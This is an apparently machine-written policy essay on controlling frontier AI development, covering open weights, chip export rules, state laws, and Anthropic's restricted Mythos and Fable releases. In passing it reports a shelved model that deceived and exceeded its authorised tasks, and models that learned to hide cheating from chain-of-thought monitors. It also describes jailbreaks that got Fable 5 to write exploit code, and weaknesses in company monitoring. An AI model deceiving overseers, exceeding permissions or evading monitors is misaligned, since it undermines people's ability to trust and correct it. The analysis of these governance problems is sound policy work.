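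The letter is weaker evidence about the field as a whole, because people who disagreed with it did not sign. The first twenty people listed on its website are all at American-owned organisations, while the best open-weight model comes from China. An agreement among the leading American companies could gain a few months, but a longer agreement would need Chinese companies too.

### Substitutes and demand

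A safer kind of AI would replace the current kind only if it could do the same paid work. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed systems that explain and predict but do not pursue goals of their own. Narrow systems, such as programs that predict protein shapes, are another candidate. Both could be very valuable to science.

But customers increasingly pay for AI that acts. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown to more than $65 billion because of coding and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps without a person directing each one. A developer whose systems only answered questions would give up much of that business.

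Buyers might accept a safer substitute that was a few months behind the frontier if it was cheap enough. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that either an open or a closed model can do tasks that would take less than eight hours. It puts the best open model three points behind the closed leader on one index, at 60 per cent of the price. Today's open-weight models are not that safer substitute, however, because users can remove their guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes.

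AI most clearly fails the condition on demand. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, or fifteenfold over the two years. The annualised rate for the first part of 2026 was eightfold. The industry that overcame export limits on encryption had much less money at stake.

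Governments want the technology too. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Vermeer suggests that competition between countries might be the greatest source of risk from AI development. After the Second World War, some American policymakers thought the United States could keep nuclear weapons to itself indefinitely, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Vermeer warns that hopes of a monopoly on frontier AI may be just as unrealistic.

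### Can rules keep up?

METR's November report estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement is Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. Bot Mutiny reports that progress on that index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

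Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so AI may be improving more slowly at messier work.

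Other evidence supports some acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of it in three of four measures by April. It attributed the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

The next table converts the time that earlier rule changes took into months of AI progress at the pace of 2024 and 2025.

| Earlier rule change | Time taken | Equivalent progress at 1.4 times the old pace | At 1.9 times |
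|---|---|---|---|
| NIH's regular revisions, 1978 to 1982 | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| Replacement of the 2024 pathogen policy | 14 months | 20 months | 27 months |
| First large cuts to the recombinant DNA rules | 30 months | 42 months | 57 months |

Only the first of these would be fast enough to be useful. If officials took fourteen months to write a rule about the most capable models of the day, and open-weight developers caught up in four, anyone could have downloaded an equivalent model for the last ten months of the drafting. Governments can move faster when they already have a relevant power, such as export licensing, but they can then act only on what that power covers.

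Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks the pace could increase much further. Cotra starts by attributing capability growth to two inputs, more training compute and better methods. Suppose each used to supply one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four and compute still supplies one, better methods must supply three, which means methods are improving three times as fast as before.

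Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the supply of experimental compute has not sped up, tripling the rate of discovery requires nine times as much effective labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times to allow for uncertainty, then raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. A naive extrapolation, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, leads to superintelligence within a year.

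The result depends heavily on the first number. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same steps give a labour speed-up of about three instead of nine. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve, but METR warned in its May review that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. The extrapolation is therefore a poor forecast, but it is a good reason not to count on having several years to revise the rules.

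### Are model weights speech?

American law could make it harder to restrict the publication of open-weight models. The Bernstein opinion, later withdrawn, protected encryption source code because cryptographers used it to exchange ideas. That reasoning applies well to AI papers and training code but poorly to weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation of anything. But researchers learn from weights by studying and modifying them, so a developer could argue that publishing them is scientific communication.

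The Junger ruling probably matters more than the withdrawn opinion, which binds nobody. A court that followed Junger would weigh national security against the protection for code. It could accept limits on weights that gave users a serious weapon, if the government had good evidence and the rule was narrow. It would be much more likely to strike down a rule that required a licence before publishing any weights at all.

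Vermeer expects open-source AI to give governments trouble similar to what they had with encryption, and advises against relying on control over the distribution of software or weights. Even a rule that survived in court would have to take effect before publication, because a government cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. Such a rule also would not bind a Chinese developer. Rules on the sale of chips or the operation of data centres mostly avoid the speech question, which is another reason to prefer them.

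### Steer, halt or leave alone?

Supporters of steering AI through compute can point out that the most effective past controls were on physical things. Vermeer suggests that an international structure like the one for nuclear technology might suit AI that poses serious risks, takes large resources to build and depends on hardware someone can monitor. Frontier training fits that description today. Epoch expects that the top companies may use a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, which would tighten the chokepoint by tying their growth more closely to total chip production. A temporary lead can also be enough if software companies use it to repair flaws before attackers get equally capable models.

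Automated research still needs chips, because AI systems have to run experiments. But a moderate limit on compute might achieve little. In Cotra's model, if labour and experimental compute matter equally, halving the compute slows discovery by 29 per cent, and doubling the AI labour makes up the loss. A limit would have to be severe, or tighten continually, to hold back a company whose AI labour was growing quickly.

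Those who want a halt, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), can use the same evidence. Steering requires someone to separate the dangerous part of the research from the rest, and nobody can yet do that for a general model before training it. A 48 per cent fall in restricted work would be a great success against ordinary accidents, but it would mostly delay the harm if a single uncontrollable system could do permanent damage, as a single mirror bacterium could. A ban on training above a fixed size would also be easier to check than a forecast of what a model might do, and easier to agree on before AI research speeds up further.

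However, a halt would need the same control over chips as steering, and the consent of companies and governments that would have much more to lose. The permitted size would also have to keep shrinking as methods improved. The comparison of GPT-5 with Kimi K2.5, which is only one uncertain case, suggests it would have to shrink about tenfold every six months. The alternative would be to stop research on better methods as well, which outsiders can hardly see.

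The third conclusion is that controls on AI development are unworkable, unwarranted or both. Developers release weights that nobody can recall, and a frontier capability may run on a home computer a year after it first appears. Restrictions would also harm people who depend on models they can run themselves. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who use a phone without a signal to diagnose diseased cassava. The early fears about recombinant DNA proved exaggerated, and export limits on encryption still left websites vulnerable fifteen years after the limits ended. On this view, governments would do better to strengthen defences and deal with particular harms as they appear.

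Makrehchi offers some historical support, arguing that societies eventually absorbed even the most disruptive technologies through new norms and institutions. But printing and industrialisation took decades or longer to spread, and Makrehchi thinks treaties may be too slow for AI. Makrehchi's proposed test of whether AI is different is whether systems materially improve their own training without human oversight. METR's estimate is the strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but it does not show that AI meets Makrehchi's test, since people still work alongside the AI at Anthropic.

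## What happened when these mechanisms were tried on AI?

Governments and companies have tried most of these mechanisms on frontier AI. Appeals to developers changed almost nothing. Anyone who controlled access to a model could restrict it within hours, but the broadest restrictions lasted only weeks. The best evidence of improved safety comes from a limited release that let software companies look for flaws before attackers had an equally capable model.

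### More declarations from Asilomar

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, held an invitation-only conference at Asilomar. The conference produced 23 voluntary principles for AI, which thousands of people and organisations have signed. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful models for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it.

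No leading developer is known to have paused after the open letter calling for a pause. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* says that development seemed to speed up, and that Elon Musk signed the letter and then launched an AI company. The letter may have made the public more aware of the danger, but it did not change the research.

In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that the institute copied the faults of the 1975 conference. Experts again chose one another, set the agenda and gave the public a finished document. Prominent critics of the AI industry, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, did not take part, and many participants had a financial interest in AI. Paul Berg himself had warned in 2008 that it would be too late for this approach once company scientists "begin to dominate the research enterprise".

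Berg's point explains the failure better than the choice of attendees does. A more representative conference might have written fairer principles, but companies could still have ignored them. The 1975 recommendations became conditions of NIH grants sixteen months later, whereas nobody could make the 2017 principles a condition of funding that AI companies needed.

Blue and Hogan also complain that the principles dwelt on speculative dangers and neglected existing harms such as surveillance and discrimination. The principles did neglect these harms, but the dangers look less speculative now that AI models have broken into real companies' systems.

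A second Asilomar declaration on AI appeared in June 2026. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven principles, following a meeting of more than 100 experts that April. One is a clear prohibition on AI systems authorising the use of nuclear weapons. Another asks developers to assess dangerous capabilities before release. Only the organisers adopted the principles, so even the participants are not bound by them. A companion article, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026), notes that AI companies have often stopped short of restricting their own valuable models.

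### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, the day before that meeting opened, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a valuable general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to about 50 organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), companies critical to the internet and open-source maintainers got priority for access. The programmer Simon Willison, who had no part in the decision, thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

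This was differential development on a small scale, because defenders got the tool before attackers did. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within eight weeks. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. If the partners could repair 250 flaws a week, repairing 10,000 would take 40 weeks, and about 3,500 would still be open when a six-month lead ended. Attackers could then find many of them with their own model.

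On 2 June Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cybersecurity, which would put the first freely available equivalent in October or November. The restriction therefore probably mattered for about half a year.

The public got the model's other abilities sooner. On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, which it described as similarly capable but with safeguards that block dangerous requests. A week earlier, the company had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had developed safeguards strong enough for a general release of such capabilities. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before the launch, so the safeguards may have been nearly ready when it wrote that. But the company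 was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and outsiders had little time to judge the safeguards.

A version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, went only to approved users. The restriction continued with its November 2026 successor, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as available only to vetted security teams and life scientists.

Vetting users does not ensure that they will use a model only for defence. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* mentions a *Financial Times* report that the NSA was using Mythos for cyberattacks. Anthropic's programme made it harder for criminals to get the model, but could not stop a government from using it for attacks.

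### Eighteen days without Fable

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government new models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thought, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, that the order contained the beginnings of a workable system but should have been compulsory.

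Ten days later, the government found a way to compel Anthropic. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the restriction the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

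The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive reportedly called the Treasury secretary about it. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the White House had first asked Dario Amodei to repair or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

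Anthropic argued that the discovery was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, removing Fable did not prevent anyone from obtaining the exploit with another model.

The government had better grounds for worry than this one jailbreak. A British government team reported that it got Fable 5 to answer malicious questions within hours and, after two more days, could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack. Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that enables a wide range of harmful behaviour. But the Center for AI Safety points out that Anthropic itself considered the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so the strength of those safeguards mattered a great deal.

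There was no agreed scale for deciding who was right. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first point if weaker models could produce the same results.

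The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day with a new filter that, according to Anthropic, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but stops harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and more help with testing them. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) concludes that the market had otherwise returned to where it was before the order.

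Anthropic complied at once, but the order probably did little to reduce the danger. If Sacks's account of Amodei's refusal is right, the order may have hurried the company into building the filter. It also interrupted defensive work. A British member of parliament complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. French politicians urged Europeans to support Mistral, a Paris company, but eighteen days was too short to show whether customers would switch. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the order was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere.

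### Does the comparison with encryption fit?

The 2026 order was far easier to enforce than the encryption rules of the 1990s. Anthropic's models run on servers it can control, so the company could switch them off worldwide, whereas the government could not recall an encryption program once somebody had posted it abroad.

Export control law fits hosted models badly. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export controls are designed for things that cross a border, while a hosted model stays in the United States and foreigners use it there. The government relied on the idea of a "deemed export", which treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even inside the country. Anthropic obeyed instead of suing, so no court decided whether this idea covers access to a hosted model.

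Both episodes also affected Americans. Software companies sold them the weaker ciphers made for export because producing two versions cost too much. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew Fable in the United States too.

Current restrictions largely miss open-weight models. Officials cannot switch off copies that people have downloaded, and Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the administration was not enforcing Biden-era export controls on models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) argues that controls can still help after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. The restrictions are therefore strictest on the models whose developers can most easily monitor users and withdraw access.

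### A voluntary system that companies obey

The threat of another order has affected more models than the order itself did. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". *Axios* reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now need permission in practice, whatever the executive order says.

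The centre opposes the administration on many subjects but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to the secrecy. The government reportedly finished its testing framework in early August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit to obtain information about the framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that it was still unclear which models it covered. Without published criteria, a company cannot know in advance what would make a model acceptable, and the public cannot tell whether a decision was made for safety or as a favour or punishment.

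Punishment was a plausible motive. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon labeling it a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow certain military uses of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported the complaint that officials were using regulation against a company they disliked. This suspicion became more credible in October, when Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, argued that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

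*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues for a middle option. On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) had supported something similar, a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a clear and open process.

### What the states require

Three states have passed their own laws, described in *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

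| State | In force from | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws make research more visible but let companies choose most of their own limits. A developer could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic, with annualised revenue of more than $65 billion, takes in that much about every eight minutes, so bad publicity would probably worry it more than the fine.

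It is too early to judge the New York and Illinois laws. The independent audits look most promising, because an auditor could notice when a company's practice differs from its published framework. But Congress might override parts of these laws before the audits begin. The Center for AI Safety reports that two members of the House published a draft bill in June that would limit state laws on AI development while adding federal audits.

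### Chip exports

The United States licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and much of the dispute is now about computers outside both countries. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, dated 2 December 2026, describes a November rule that stops Chinese developers from renting American computing power in overseas data centres and requires licences for five countries where officials think chips are likely to be diverted. The same month, the Commerce Department restricted trade with seven companies in Southeast Asia, including one under investigation for supplying Chinese customers.

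Smuggling and overseas rental are clear examples of displacement. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement could give the United States 12 times as much computing power as Chinese firms can use in 2027, while under a looser policy the gap would peak at 7 times. By 2030 the gap would be 5 to 17 times under strict enforcement and 3 to 5 times under the looser policy, depending on how many chips China makes. If Chinese production grows quickly, strict controls could end up no better than loose ones. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that tighter controls would encourage that growth.

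### Limits that companies set for themselves

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cites reports that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

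OpenAI's delay is good evidence that a company will sometimes follow its own rule when that costs money. But the delay was short, and OpenAI might have held the model back without a safety standard, because a model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. Customers could use rival models in the meantime. A rule about release also does not prevent a company from training a model or using it internally, which matters if the main danger is AI that speeds up AI research.

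Anthropic tried to address that danger more directly by limiting Fable's help with the development of frontier AI models. According to the Center for AI Safety, the company first planned to pass such requests to a weaker model without telling the user. It made the switch visible after AI researchers objected. Critics suspected that Anthropic wanted to hold back competitors. The limit applied to customers, who could turn to other companies' models, and did not slow research inside Anthropic.

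### Findings that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November assessment for a similar purpose. It let METR see material that the public could not, which is the kind of limited sharing that officials failed to arrange for the H5N1 papers.

The redactions may slow rivals that would otherwise copy Anthropic's methods. But they cannot hide the main result, that research is going about twice as fast, and other companies can infer from it that such methods exist and are worth looking for. A rival with its own models and engineers may find them anyway. Nobody outside Anthropic has measured how long the redactions delay rivals.

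The drawback is easier to identify, because withholding evidence can also hide bad news. In its October review of Anthropic's risk report, METR disclosed that examples left out of the public version had led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader with only the public evidence would have been too confident in the monitoring. METR could correct that impression only because Anthropic had given it access, which another company could refuse to do.

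The government has also withheld findings. Days after the June executive order, officials reportedly told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to stop publishing its model evaluations. If the centre finds a serious weakness, the developer's customers may not learn of it, even if the developer does.

### Safer methods and readable reasoning

Funding for safer designs has been small by the industry's standards. Yoshua Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 with about $30 million from donors to develop the safer systems he has proposed. Companies are spending nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, and LawZero's funding is about 0.003 per cent of that. Its research could still produce a useful monitor for other models, but it has not drawn the leading companies away from AI agents.

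A less demanding proposal concerned the models developers already build. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people who read it can sometimes catch a plan to cheat. In July 2025 *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked developers to measure how readable this reasoning is and to consider its readability when choosing training methods. OpenAI researchers had already found that penalising a model for writing about cheating could teach it to cheat without writing about it.

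Developers followed part of the request. OpenAI published a set of tests that December and found that the reasoning of most leading models was fairly useful for monitoring. Outsiders cannot easily check whether any company has given up a profitable training method to keep reasoning readable, because companies often show customers only a summary of the reasoning. The proposal has the advantage that readable reasoning also helps engineers find faults, so companies have a reason to keep it as long as they give up little to do so.

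### Proposals to slow the pace

On 4 June 2026, five days before it released Fable, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It would not pause alone, because that could let the least cautious developers catch up. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of 28 July, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories were asking for the means to slow down later, which helps explain why people who disagreed about whether to slow down now could sign it.

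Amodei called for a slowdown in September and published a more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in November. The plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

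The waiting period is the part that would directly slow automated research. It is short enough for companies to accept but could still erase the lead of a developer that waits alone. Suppose a developer is four months ahead and waits 75 days with each new generation. If its rivals work at the same speed but never wait, it loses its lead during the second wait. Rhodium Group makes the same point about countries. By Amodei's reasoning, the United States can pace itself only if China slows down too, so the plan depends on the chip controls.

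Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk supported Amodei's September call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Their agreement is notable because they compete with one another, but a company that endorses a slowdown gives up little until a rule makes it wait. Musk's signature on the 2023 letter is a reason for caution about such endorsements.

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. The objection has some merit for compulsory assessments and testing, which a company worth nearly $1 trillion can afford more easily than a new one, though a revenue threshold like New York's $500 million would exempt most newcomers. It applies less to the waiting period, which would mainly affect companies with the strongest models, including Amodei's.
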